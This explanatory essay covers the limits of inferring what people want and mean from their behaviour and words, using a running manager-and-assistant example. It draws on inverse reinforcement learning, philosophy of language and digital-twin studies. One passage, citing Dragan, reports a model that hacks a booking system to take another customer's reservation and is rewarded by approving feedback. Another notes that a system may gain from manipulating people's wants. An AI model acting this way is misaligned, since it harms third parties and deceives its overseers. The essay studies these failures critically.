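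Simplicity usually helps people choose between theories that make different predictions. Here the predictions are identical, so a program's being shorter is no reason to think it describes what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't either, because the greedy pair has a trivial planner and the indifferent pair has a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but admit mixtures of them, such as one that treats her as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

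### What it costs to serve the wrong reward

An assistant that only had to forecast the manager's edits, or copy them, could ignore all this. The choice of explanation matters when the assistant has to do better than she does or act where she hasn't acted. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, which is the value of the best policy for a person minus the value of the policy the assistant actually follows. They take from Everitt and colleagues, who studied corrupted reward signals, a bound on how well an assistant can do if any reward function might be the true one:

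for every policy, the largest regret over all reward functions ≥ ½ × the largest regret possible

The reason is that every reward function has a negative. For the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, any policy the assistant follows lies somewhere in that gap. The policy's distance from the top is its regret under that reward function, and its distance from the bottom is its regret under the negative. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one is half of it or more.

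Suppose that keeping a single paragraph and cutting it can each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the manager. The largest possible regret is 2, which the assistant incurs if it cuts the paragraph when she values keeping it at 1 and cutting it at −1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whether she strongly wants the paragraph kept or strongly wants it cut, and no strategy can guarantee less. This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, so it doesn't show how much she is likely to lose with an ordinary assistant.

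Gorman and Armstrong built a small simulation of a less extreme failure. A recommender system offers each user one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Users are more likely to finish a video that matches their preferences, and also one whose tricks, such as cliffhangers, match their weaknesses. A system that knew both, and so could predict users' behaviour without any learning, got them to finish about 77% of the videos but left them worse off on average than if they had done something else, with a score of about −2.4. A system that chose only by their preferences got them to finish 46% and left them better off, with a score of about +3. These figures depend on formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose, but they show how a system can predict people perfectly and still harm them by treating their weaknesses as things they want.

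A machine can also influence the behaviour it learns from. If a manipulative advert makes someone buy a product, her purchase fits both the theory that she wants it and the theory that the advert overrode her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that assigns even a small probability to the first theory may gain, by its own estimate, from steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

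### Ten cuts and 490 million to one

Even an ordinary model of how people plan can lead to the wrong conclusion about a person's goal. In the assistant's Boltzmann model, with β = 2, each cut she made multiplied the odds of "short report" over "thorough report" by e². If the two goals start out equally likely, ten cuts bring the odds to e²⁰, or about 490 million to 1.

Now suppose that she made all ten cuts because of deadlines. A long paragraph takes time to check, so when she is short of time she cuts it, whichever kind of report she wants. The cuts were then equally likely under both goals, so they don't show which she has, and the correct odds are still 1 to 1. Another ten cuts would raise the assistant's odds to about 235 quadrillion to 1, while the correct odds would not change. The model allows for random slips, which tend to cancel out over a long record, but a deadline pushes her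 toward cutting every time.

The assistant would have done much better with a little doubt about its model. Suppose it had started with a 1% chance that deadlines make her cut everything regardless of her goal. After ten cuts, its odds for "short report" would be about 29 to 1 instead of 490 million to 1. After fifty, they would be about 1.2 to 1. Under the Boltzmann model, even a manager who wants a short report keeps a paragraph about 12% of the time, so fifty cuts in a row are strong evidence against that model. More data can therefore show the assistant that the cuts are uninformative about her goal, but only if someone has thought to include deadlines as a possible explanation. Even then, the assistant would have to see her edit without a deadline to learn what she wants.

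### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much error three standard behavioural models can tolerate in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The models assume that the person acts optimally, follows the Boltzmann model, or maximises causal entropy, which means roughly that she seeks reward while keeping her behaviour as random as she can.

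Some ambiguity remains even if the model is exactly right. Under the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, complete knowledge of a person's behaviour determines her reward function except for two kinds of change. The first kind gives her a bonus when she reaches some stage of her work and takes it back, with an adjustment for the delay, when she moves on. The second shifts value between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average value. Neither affects how she would rank policies in that environment, so the ambiguity is harmless there. A perfectly optimal person reveals less, because her behaviour shows which policies are best for her but generally not how she would rank the rest.

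The leftover ambiguity can become harmful when circumstances change. Suppose the director approves half of the reports that the manager sends him. She may value an approval at 1 and a rejection at 0, or she may value sending a report at 0.5 whatever he decides. Sending is worth 0.5 on average either way, so she behaves identically. If a new director approves nine reports in ten, sending becomes worth 0.9 in the first case and stays at 0.5 in the second. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three models can guarantee a usable reward function in an environment that responds differently to her actions, however slight the difference. The same is true if the reward function is used with a different discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. After either change, some reward functions that fit her old behaviour are as far apart in the new setting as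 Skalse and Abate's measure allows.

They then considered what happens when the behavioural model is wrong. An observer using the Boltzmann model can still find the policies that are best for a person, as long as that person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often in each situation. To recover the person's complete ranking of policies, the observer can be wrong only about β. This tolerance helps somewhat, since the assistant has no obvious way to know β. But a manager who wants thorough reports and keeps cutting them under deadline fails even the looser condition, because the action she takes most often is not the best one for her.

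The model that assumes she acts optimally fails if her behaviour is even slightly suboptimal. All three models also fail if the observer is wrong about her discount rate or how her environment responds to her actions, and even a mild mistake about either can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. None of them guarantees that behaviour close to the model's predictions will yield a reward function close to the true one. Skalse and Abate's results concern guarantees, so they don't show how large the errors usually are.

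### Learning from someone's mistakes

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured such errors using simulated people, because no one can look up a real person's reward function to check an inference against it. Asking people what they want would not solve this, since the experimenters would have to assume how accurately people report it.

The simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control, and an observer used Bayes' rule to infer what each of them wanted. An observer that wrongly treated a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases the observer did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. It may therefore be enough for the manager's assistant to know that deadlines make her cut things, without knowing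 exactly how much.

More surprisingly, Chan and her colleagues found that an observer who models a bias correctly can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

In one test, a simulated driver had one of four reward functions, and an observer had to work out which. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if her reward function gave speed enough weight, and the observer gained about half the information needed to identify the function with certainty.

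Random mistakes can also reveal how strong a preference is. A perfectly rational manager who slightly prefers short reports makes the same cuts as one who strongly prefers them. But if a manager sometimes makes mistakes, and the assistant knows how the chance of a mistake depends on what is at stake, the assistant can infer the strength of her preference from how often she makes them.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates a forgetful person who looks at an object in one room of a maze, then has to remember it and walk to the matching object elsewhere. At each step she may forget what she saw, and she then acts sensibly on what she still believes. If her memory is poor, she may turn back to look again, which seems irrational to an observer who knows what she has already seen. From fewer than 100 steps, the paper's method estimated her rate of forgetting to within about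 0.01 on average.

This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Zhu and colleagues supplied the layout of the maze, the person's goal and the way her memory fails. The method only had to estimate her rate of forgetting and her current beliefs. A simulated assistant then used these estimates to decide whether to leave her alone, remind her of what she had seen or tell her where to go. The method could help an assistant that knows its user's goal, but the manager's assistant doesn't know the manager's goal.

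### Two worlds with the same record

Real assistants never have a person's complete policy. They have a record of what she happened to do, and two people with different wants can leave the same record. Alpay and Alpay (2026) state the consequence as a proposition in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*. If two possible worlds would produce the same records with the same probabilities, but the person prefers a different action in each, then any procedure that uses only the record must have an error rate of at least one half in at least one of them.

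For example, the manager may want her forty old drafts archived, or she may want them deleted. She has never touched the folder before, so her year of edits would be the same either way. If the assistant responds to that record by archiving with probability 0.7 and deleting with probability 0.3, it will be right 70% of the time when she wants the drafts archived and 30% when she wants them deleted. Whatever probabilities it uses, the two success rates can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one is 50% or lower. More edits of the same kind wouldn't change this.

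The proof is correct but short, because the proposition assumes the hard part, that two such worlds exist. In a preprint dated 12 October 2026, Alpay and Alpay describe the proposition as a deliberately restricted version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The proposition's bound is a worst case. If 95% of managers with this record want their drafts archived, an assistant that always archives will be right for them and wrong for the other 5%.

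Alpay and Alpay add that failing to identify what someone wants is different from finding that she wants to wait. An assistant that leaves the folder alone has also made a choice, although the manager can easily reverse it in this case.

### What can break the tie

The manager's folder is a case of missing behaviour. She would answer "archive or delete?" differently in the two worlds, so the assistant could tell them apart by asking her. An experiment can also supply missing behaviour. To find out whether deadlines explain her cuts, the assistant could give her a draft a week early and see whether she still makes them.

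Asking the manager questions or running experiments doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a complete policy already includes her answer to every question and her response to every experiment. A manager with the indifferent planner would say "I want a short report" whatever she wanted. Her words are evidence of what she wants only if the assistant assumes that she usually knows what she wants and says so honestly. With that assumption, one sentence from her can settle a question about her intent that a lifetime of her edits would leave open.

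Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour that an observer could not deduce from behaviour alone. Gorman and Armstrong's examples include the assumptions that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that a person's moral values matter more than her tastes when the two conflict. They argue that learning human values has to be "at least semi-supervised", with normative assumptions as the labelled examples, and that no one could write out all of these assumptions by hand. Programmers may also add assumptions without noticing, for instance when they correct what they see as an obvious error in the data.

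One objection to the theorem is that people regularly infer what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Because the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people who agree must already share normative assumptions, and that a machine with the same assumptions could make the same inferences. Philosophers of language discuss a related idea called charity, the practice of interpreting others as mostly sensible.

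But people only partly share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles. Some participants in the second study changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A machine that learned its assumptions from the manager's colleagues might therefore interpret her behaviour differently from one that learned them from her family.

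Inferring a person's intent requires assumptions even if we can look inside their brain. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that his hand is even better. She calls in both cases. If she were a computer program, her code could show which calculation she had made, but only if a variable called "Bob's behaviour" really represented Bob's behaviour. For a human brain, someone would first have to work out which activity represents what, and this also requires interpretation.

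### What the theorem means for a real assistant

Developers are unlikely to build an assistant that treats its user as hating everything she does. Real systems come with normative assumptions, and those based on language models can absorb many of them from text in which people describe what others wanted and where they went wrong. Anca Dragan recalls in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that she used to worry about a robot that is told to clean up a room and finds a house of cards in it. She had no way to get the robot to recognize that the instruction didn't cover the cards. She says Google's Gemini model now recognizes that the person probably cares about them.

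This progress is compatible with the theorem, since the text already contains people's judgements about each other's wants as well as their behaviour. It is still difficult to choose between sensible explanations, such as preference, fatigue and a page limit. Dragan describes a similar difficulty in training models on human feedback. A user asks a model for a table at a full restaurant, and the model hacks the booking system and puts her name on another customer's reservation. She sees only that she has a table and gives a thumbs up. A developer who treats her approval as an informed judgement will reward the hack. Dragan says that keeping the system uncertain about what people want helps with gaps in the feedback, but that the system will still draw wrong conclusions if the feedback is systematically biased.

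The theorem also limits what an overseer can learn from an assistant's forecasts of her behaviour. Forecasts in unusual weeks can rule out many poor explanations, such as a habit that would have ended when the director left. They cannot distinguish a preference from a mistake she makes every time, because both lead to the same forecast. The manager would learn more by asking the assistant to edit a report for her and checking whether the warning about the sales forecast is still there. If the assistant has cut it, it may have taken her mistake for a preference, even if it had predicted all her edits correctly.

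## Can two parties share a language and still misunderstand each other?

If the assistant can't tell from the manager's record whether she wants her forty old drafts archived or deleted, it can ask. Suppose she answers "archive them", meaning that it should put them in a subfolder where her team can still find them. But in the company's storage software, "archive" moves files to a server that erases them after ninety days, and the assistant understands the word in that sense. Both are using ordinary English, and nothing in the exchange shows that they mean different things.

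Her answer is therefore one more piece of behaviour to interpret. To understand what interpretation requires, philosophers have mainly studied the hardest case, in which the interpreter and the speaker share no language. That case shows how much people who do share a language take for granted.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who has to translate a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests his guess by asking "gavagai?" in front of other rabbits and squirrels and noting when people agree. Quine called this radical translation.

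These tests can rule out "squirrel", but some alternatives would pass all of them. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts still attached to each other and a rabbit stage, meaning a brief stretch of a rabbit's life. Nobody can point to one of these without pointing to the others.

The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour "rabbit", since they are different parts of one animal. But as the encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains, he must first translate the native words for "the same", and more than one translation will fit what he has heard. If the expression he takes to mean "is the same as" really means "belongs to the same animal as", people talking about rabbit parts would also say yes. By adjusting several translations at once, he can fit either account of "gavagai" to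 every answer he gets.

Quine thought the same is true of whole languages. Two complete translation manuals could each fit everything speakers would say in any circumstances and still disagree about what many sentences mean. He also made the point about a single speaker. In principle, someone could match the sentences of her language with one another in a way that left all her dispositions to speak unchanged, although the matched sentences were not even loosely equivalent. The argument therefore applies to two English-speaking colleagues as well as to the linguist.

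In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Bostrom stresses that Quine meant that no fact makes one translation manual right and another wrong, not that the right translation is hard to find. Dolan (1967) objected that Quine's criteria for judging a manual leave out much of the relevant evidence, so indeterminacy doesn't follow from them. For example, a real linguist would also know that people hunt, count and cook whole rabbits. A defender of Quine could answer that such facts explain why everyone prefers "rabbit" but don't make it the correct translation.

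### Solving for belief and meaning together

Donald Davidson developed Quine's thought experiment into what he called radical interpretation, which starts from the sentences a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which she holds them true. But she holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes. Suppose a manager calls a thirty-page appendix "short". She may think it has only five pages, or she may use "short" for anything under fifty. An interpreter can't tell which from her remark alone, because it depends on both what she believes about the appendix and what she means by "short".

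Davidson's solution was to hold the speaker's beliefs roughly fixed. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that most of what the speaker believes is true, especially about things in plain view, and uses this assumption to work out what her words mean. Once he has a reading that works in most cases, he can identify particular mistakes. If the manager calls five-page memos short and thirty-page reports long, she has probably misjudged the appendix. Davidson considered charity necessary for interpretation, because without it nothing would connect the speaker's words to what the interpreter can observe.

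Charity can go wrong if the interpreter applies it mechanically. Suppose the manager writes that the client report is finished, unaware that a colleague has just replaced it with an incomplete version. The folder also contains a finished report for another client, which she has never opened. An interpreter who only tried to make her statements true would decide that she meant the second report. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. Under this principle, the interpreter should prefer the reading on which her beliefs and desires are related to each other and to her surroundings much as the interpreter's own would be. On that reading she means the report she has been working on, and her mistake is understandable because she doesn't know it was replaced.

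In 1974 David Lewis asked whether an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl could work out Karl's beliefs and desires from those facts. The interpreter would know about Karl's brain, surroundings and history, and what he would do in any situation. Lewis developed his answer over two decades, and *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) reconstructs it from his papers and letters.

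Lewis's account has two main parts. The first is a set of principles of fit, which connect beliefs and desires to their causes and effects. In a simplified version, a probability distribution P represents what Karl believes, and a function U represents how much he values each way the world could be. P and U fit him if, whatever evidence he received, he would do what was best according to U and to P updated on that evidence.

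Lewis expected many different assignments to pass this test. Suppose the manager cuts the warning about the sales forecast. She may think the warning has a 50% chance of alarming the client, with a loss to her of 10 units of value if it does. Or she may think the chance is 10% and the loss would be 50. The expected loss is 5 either way, so she behaves the same. New evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If a worried email from the client doubled the odds of alarm, the expected loss would rise to about 6.7 in the first case and 9.1 in the second. But Lewis argued that more thorough rearrangements of beliefs and desires could fit her responses to all possible evidence.

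The second part of the account, which Elliott calls the principles of humanity, provides a way to choose between them. It includes presumptions about what people can reasonably want, which hypotheses they find plausible and which ideas are too contrived to be what someone believes. Lewis thought, for instance, that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Elliott compares this with assigning numbers to temperatures, where the physical relations between hotter and colder fit several scales, and someone has to choose a zero and a unit to settle on one.

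These presumptions resemble the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer must add to behaviour. For Lewis, though, they are part of what makes a state a belief or a desire. He could therefore reject the idea of a manager who wants the opposite of everything she does, because such "wants" would not count as desires. His account is less useful for choosing between explanations that are all intelligible, such as preference and tiredness. Elliott notes that the account requires people to be only roughly rational, and that Lewis accepted it would give no definite answer in many unusual cases.

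### Knowing the language but not the people

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein writes that a traveller may master the language of a country with unfamiliar traditions and still be unable to "find his feet" with its people. He remarks soon afterwards that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it.

Philosophers disagree about what prevents understanding. *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats* (Sandis, 2015) sets out several readings. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argue that a lion's natural behaviour is so far from ours that we would have no reason to count its noises as speech. Hans-Johann Glock thinks that understanding a foreign language requires shared patterns of behaviour but not shared opinions. Those patterns depend on similar senses, needs and emotions.

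Sandis distinguishes between understanding someone's words and understanding the person. He draws on a 1949 letter from Wittgenstein to his friend, the economist Piero Sraffa, written after years of conversation. Wittgenstein told Sraffa that some people can hardly make themselves understood to each other because of "the differences of their whole lives". Sandis concludes that the barrier is biographical rather than biological or metaphysical. The barrier would then be a matter of degree, and two people could fully understand each other on one subject and not at all on another.

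Rush Rhees, a friend and student of Wittgenstein, denied that a common life explains how people can converse. Sandis concludes from this that people can also come to share a life by trying to understand each other, so they need some point of entry but not a complete common culture. Peter Winch gave an example of such a point of entry. Alasdair MacIntyre had discussed a people who believed that each of them carried their soul in a piece of wood, and who anointed themselves as if for burial if they lost it. MacIntyre could make no sense of the belief, but Winch compared the practice to the remorse that someone in MacIntyre's own society might feel after losing a treasured keepsake.

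On any of these readings, a complete record of someone's private thoughts might not be enough to understand them. Wittgenstein wrote that even if a man expressed everything "within him", we would not necessarily understand him. He also suggested that we might learn from experience to foresee a person's reactions and still be unable to follow him. An assistant could similarly predict all of the manager's edits and still be unable to follow the manager.

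Sandis gives an example of fluency without understanding. In the cartoon *Futurama*, two aliens who speak English watch an episode of the sitcom *Friends* and laugh at all the jokes. Afterwards, one asks why Ross, the largest friend, doesn't simply eat the others. Until then, their laughter would have convinced most observers that they understood the show.

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the view that different people organise experience through different systems of concepts, or schemes, so that what is true in one may not even be expressible in another. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he identified a scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. Two schemes would then differ only if translation between them failed.

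*Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) reconstructs Davidson's argument by treating complete and partial failures of translation separately. If translation failed completely, the other scheme would have to be a language that was largely true but untranslatable. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of this possibility because we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. If translation failed only in part, we would have to interpret the rest charitably, by assuming broad agreement. If we then reached a sentence we couldn't match, we would have no clear way to tell whether the speakers had a different concept or just a different belief.

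Davidson's argument challenges anyone who claims that a system speaks a real language whose meaning we could never work out. It has less force against Wittgenstein than it may seem to. On Baker and Hacker's reading, the lion has no language for us to translate, and in Sandis's cases we can translate what a person says but still find the person puzzling.

### Could an AI system mean something else by our words?

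Cappelen and Dever (2024) make a similar claim in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. In one example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system hospital records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data. It finds one crucial factor and points to some instances of it: several patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may be a disease that nobody has named yet, or it may fit no human category, so that no description in our language picks out the same cases. Cappelen and Dever call this alien content.

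A system that produces English could have alien content too. Cappelen and Dever argue that when a system outputs "Lucie is high risk", the words alone don't establish that the output means that Lucie is high risk, since the system could be using them to express its own contents. They give two reasons why radical interpretation might not help. We might recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently but have no categories that matched its own. Interpretation also starts by attributing beliefs, desires or rational action to the speaker, and the system might have none of these.

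Cappelen and Dever think we could communicate even with a system whose content is alien to ours. One way is bridging, or finding a content of ours that corresponds to the alien one without being identical to it. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, so no description means quite the same, but "I am in pain" is close enough for most purposes. Another way is to adopt the alien content. If a data-mining system sorts cases reliably, people can invent a word for what it detects and learn to use it. Cappelen and Dever argue only that alien content is possible, and they offer no evidence that any existing system has it.

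*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Quine's rabbit to argue that two fluent speakers of a language may not share the same concepts, and that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can hope to share values. One of its examples is a young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a tall glass and a wide one, and insists that the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly, but they will disagree about how to do it because the child lacks the concept of volume.

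Rane and colleagues also cite an image classifier that learned to label pictures "wolf" when they had snow in the background. Its labels would have matched people's for most photographs of wolves, and the mistake would have shown only in a picture of a wolf without snow or of something else with snow. The researchers therefore argue that developers should compare how people and machines structure their concepts as well as how they use words, although they acknowledge that a model with a similar structure may not use it as people do.

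The wolf classifier is good evidence that a shared label can hide different concepts, but Quine's rabbit example does not show that AI systems are especially likely to have this problem. If his argument works, it applies to any two people, who usually understand each other anyway. Rane and colleagues also need the premise that people have similar concepts because they have similar bodies and experiences, which AI systems do not share.

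One reply is that language models learn from human text, which supplies much of what charity assumes. A radical interpreter starts with no information about how the speakers classify things, what they want or what they find obvious. A model's training text contains billions of sentences, including ones in which people count rabbits, recognise the same rabbit a day later and complain about being misunderstood, and it also records what people usually want. Rane and colleagues add that training on both images and text begins to connect words with what people see.

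This reply makes strange readings of everyday words much less likely. It better explains how a system could understand the manager than how she could understand the system, because text about human beliefs and desires gives her little evidence of whether the system has any. It also covers only uses of words that are common in the text, and the company's sense of "archive" may appear only in its software manual. Even a system that had learned every ordinary use of a word could not infer from the word alone which use the manager intended on Tuesday.

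### How much the words alone can carry

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, formalize this last point. They compare a speaker's intended meaning M with her utterance U and its context C. Context includes everything other than the present utterance, such as who is speaking, what she can see and what she said before. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice between four equally likely options has two.

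The uncertainty that the words leave about the meaning has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The last term is the uncertainty that context would remove. H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains when the listener has both the words and the full context.

For example, suppose a manager says "clean this up before Friday" and four meanings are equally likely: fix the headings, shorten the report, sort the folder or delete the drafts. That is two bits of uncertainty. If context, here the open draft and the client meeting, rules out the last two meanings, one bit remains. The manager would have to say more to remove it, and even that would not help if she had not yet decided which she wanted.

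Cheng and Cotterell then derive a ceiling on the probability p that any listener recovers the right meaning from the utterance alone:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(number of possible meanings − 1)

H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the listener is right. Because p appears on both sides, the ceiling is found numerically. With four equally likely meanings, the formula gives 25%, the success rate of a random guess. The ceiling holds because a model computes its internal representation of a message from the message, so the representation can't contain more information about the speaker's meaning than the message did. More training can help a model reach the ceiling but can't raise it.

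The upper bound may be well above what anyone can achieve. In the manager's case, the same inequality applied to the words and context together would allow a success rate of up to 81%, but a listener left with two equally likely meanings can't do better than 50%.

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the bounds on artificial languages. In one set, they built six languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Some utterances had a fixed meaning, while others gave no information about the meaning without the context. They trained small neural networks on the utterances and meanings, but not the contexts. The networks' accuracy rose as the utterances became more informative, and always stayed below the upper bound.

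They then studied Mandarin, whose speakers often leave out a pronoun that is obvious from the situation. They took 904,996 utterances from television subtitles, each with one pronoun. The pronoun was unspoken in 20.3% of them. They tested six models with between 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, half of them trained on images as well as text. A decoder used each model's internal activations to choose between twelve pronouns. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time, and none of the models did considerably better. The paper gives both 93% and 94% as the calculated ceiling.

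Because the rule never misses a spoken pronoun, its score implies that it recovered only about a quarter of the missing ones. The models could use the rest of each sentence, but it evidently helped them little. The calculated ceiling treats each utterance as one of thirteen forms, the twelve pronouns or none, so it doesn't count clues elsewhere in the sentence. Cheng and Cotterell note that larger models might come closer to the ceiling.

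The last experiment used a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured squares and a listener has to click on it. The models received the description but not the squares, and had to estimate the target colour. Cheng and Cotterell counted an answer as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the target in a colour space whose three dimensions each run from 0 to 1. They calculated a ceiling of 70% on accuracy, and no model exceeded it. To extend their theorem to a continuous range of colours, they divided the range among a set of reference points and assumed that a close enough guess always has the same nearest reference point as the true colour. This assumption can fail because two very similar colours can lie on opposite sides of a boundary, so the 70% figure is less secure than the theorem about separate meanings.

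These experiments concern only the uncertainty that context can remove. Cheng and Cotterell built the artificial languages so that words and context together always determined the meaning, and assumed the same was true of the Mandarin subtitles. For the colour game, they kept only the 38,975 rounds in which the listener clicked the right square, although a listener guessing at random would do so a third of the time. The results don't show how often people's instructions remain ambiguous in full context.

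The theorem also covers less than the paper's title may suggest. The earlier conversation, the manager's calendar and the software manual are all text, but they are part of the context when the assistant reads them, and each relevant page can raise the ceiling. The model also assumes that the speaker and listener have the same context, which the manager and her assistant do not, since only the assistant is going by the ninety-day rule.

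### Impossible, or only short of background?

The theorem about separate meanings proves that no listener can exceed the ceiling with the utterance alone, but one who also has the right context may understand perfectly. Quine's argument, if it is sound, rules out finding a uniquely correct translation. This would matter little to the manager, because two translation manuals that fit everything she would ever say also agree about which finished reports she would accept. Similarly, whether her word means "rabbit" or "all the parts of a rabbit", an assistant that brings her a rabbit has brought her both. The planner-reward theorem is more worrying in practice because its rival explanations imply different actions.

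Davidson, Grandy and Lewis show that interpretation depends on assumptions about what speakers are like, and all three think interpreters can reasonably make those assumptions. Wittgenstein's traveller does not share a way of life with the people he meets, though he might come to in time. Cappelen and Dever allow that exact translation could be impossible for some AI systems, but they expect people to find approximate translations or learn the new concepts.

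The misunderstanding about "archive" would have taken much less than any of this to clear up. If the assistant had mentioned the ninety days, the manager would have noticed the problem at once.

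## How well can AI systems model a person they have studied at length?

The assistant has a year of the manager's edits to learn from, and if it had known her well, it might have foreseen that she would want to hear about the ninety days. Researchers have tested how much a system can learn from a long record of one person, mostly by building digital twins. A digital twin is a language model given data about a particular person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. The researchers then ask the person the same questions and compare the answers.

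### What an assistant can keep

The simplest user model is a list of stored facts. The assistant writes short notes about the user, such as "prefers short reports", and software adds them to the AI model's input at the start of later conversations. The AI model itself doesn't change. A summary of past exchanges works the same way but holds more. Both lose whatever the writer left out. A note that a manager "often cuts paragraphs", for example, is true but omits the deadlines that made her do it.

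Developers can avoid this loss by putting the full record into the input. This costs more, and language models use long inputs imperfectly, partly because how well they use a passage depends on where it appears in the input.

Developers can also train the model further, so that it stores what it learns in its weights. The training data usually comes from many people. Centaur, for example, learned from more than 60,000 participants in psychological experiments. Such a model has learned how people's answers tend to go together, but it still needs information about the individual. An overseer can't read and correct a pattern in the weights the way she can a stored note.

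*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a "lossy representation" because no set of inputs fully captures a person. How much the loss matters depends on what someone wants to predict.

### From 85% to 0.20

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults by voice, for about two hours each, about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later. To build a simulated twin of each participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to imitate that person.

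In the first version of the study, the twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is a relative figure, the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. The reasoning is that a twin can hardly be expected to predict answers that the person would change. Models given only demographic facts reached about 70% on the same measure.

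The interview data were not public, so Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public dataset. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning and economic preferences, including classic experiments on biases and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product. This took each person almost two and a half hours over four sessions. The researchers held back 88 of the questions and had twins answer them. The twins scored 71.7% and the participants' own repeated answers scored 81.7%, so the twins' relative accuracy was about 88%. But answers chosen at random scored 59.2%, because the measure gives partial credit for a numerical answer that is close to the real one.

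Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) then invited the same participants to 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, misinformation and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. The researchers compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes, and also tested models that received less information or none.

| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
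|---|---|---|
| No model: answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. It is 1 if the twins' answers rose perfectly in step with people's answers and 0 if the twins' answers didn't help predict who would answer higher.

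The full record improved the correlation but made almost no difference to accuracy. Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Two people of similar background rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics may answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Twins with the full record may answer 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts the two people in the right order.

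### How both figures can be right

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question. Eighty of them say yes, and people repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A program that guesses "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time, so its relative accuracy is:

80% ÷ 90% ≈ 89%

That beats 85%, although the program knows nothing about any individual. It can't tell who will say no, so it gets no credit for correlation. (Strictly, a correlation can't be calculated when every guess is the same, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.)

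Now suppose a twin of each person answers instead. Twenty of the twins say no, and seven of those belong to people who said no themselves. Twenty people picked at random would include only four who said no, on average, so the twins' answers carry some information about the individuals. Their correlation with the real answers is 0.19, close to the mega-study's average. But the twins are right about only 74 people, which gives a relative accuracy of 82%, lower than that of the program that always guesses "yes".

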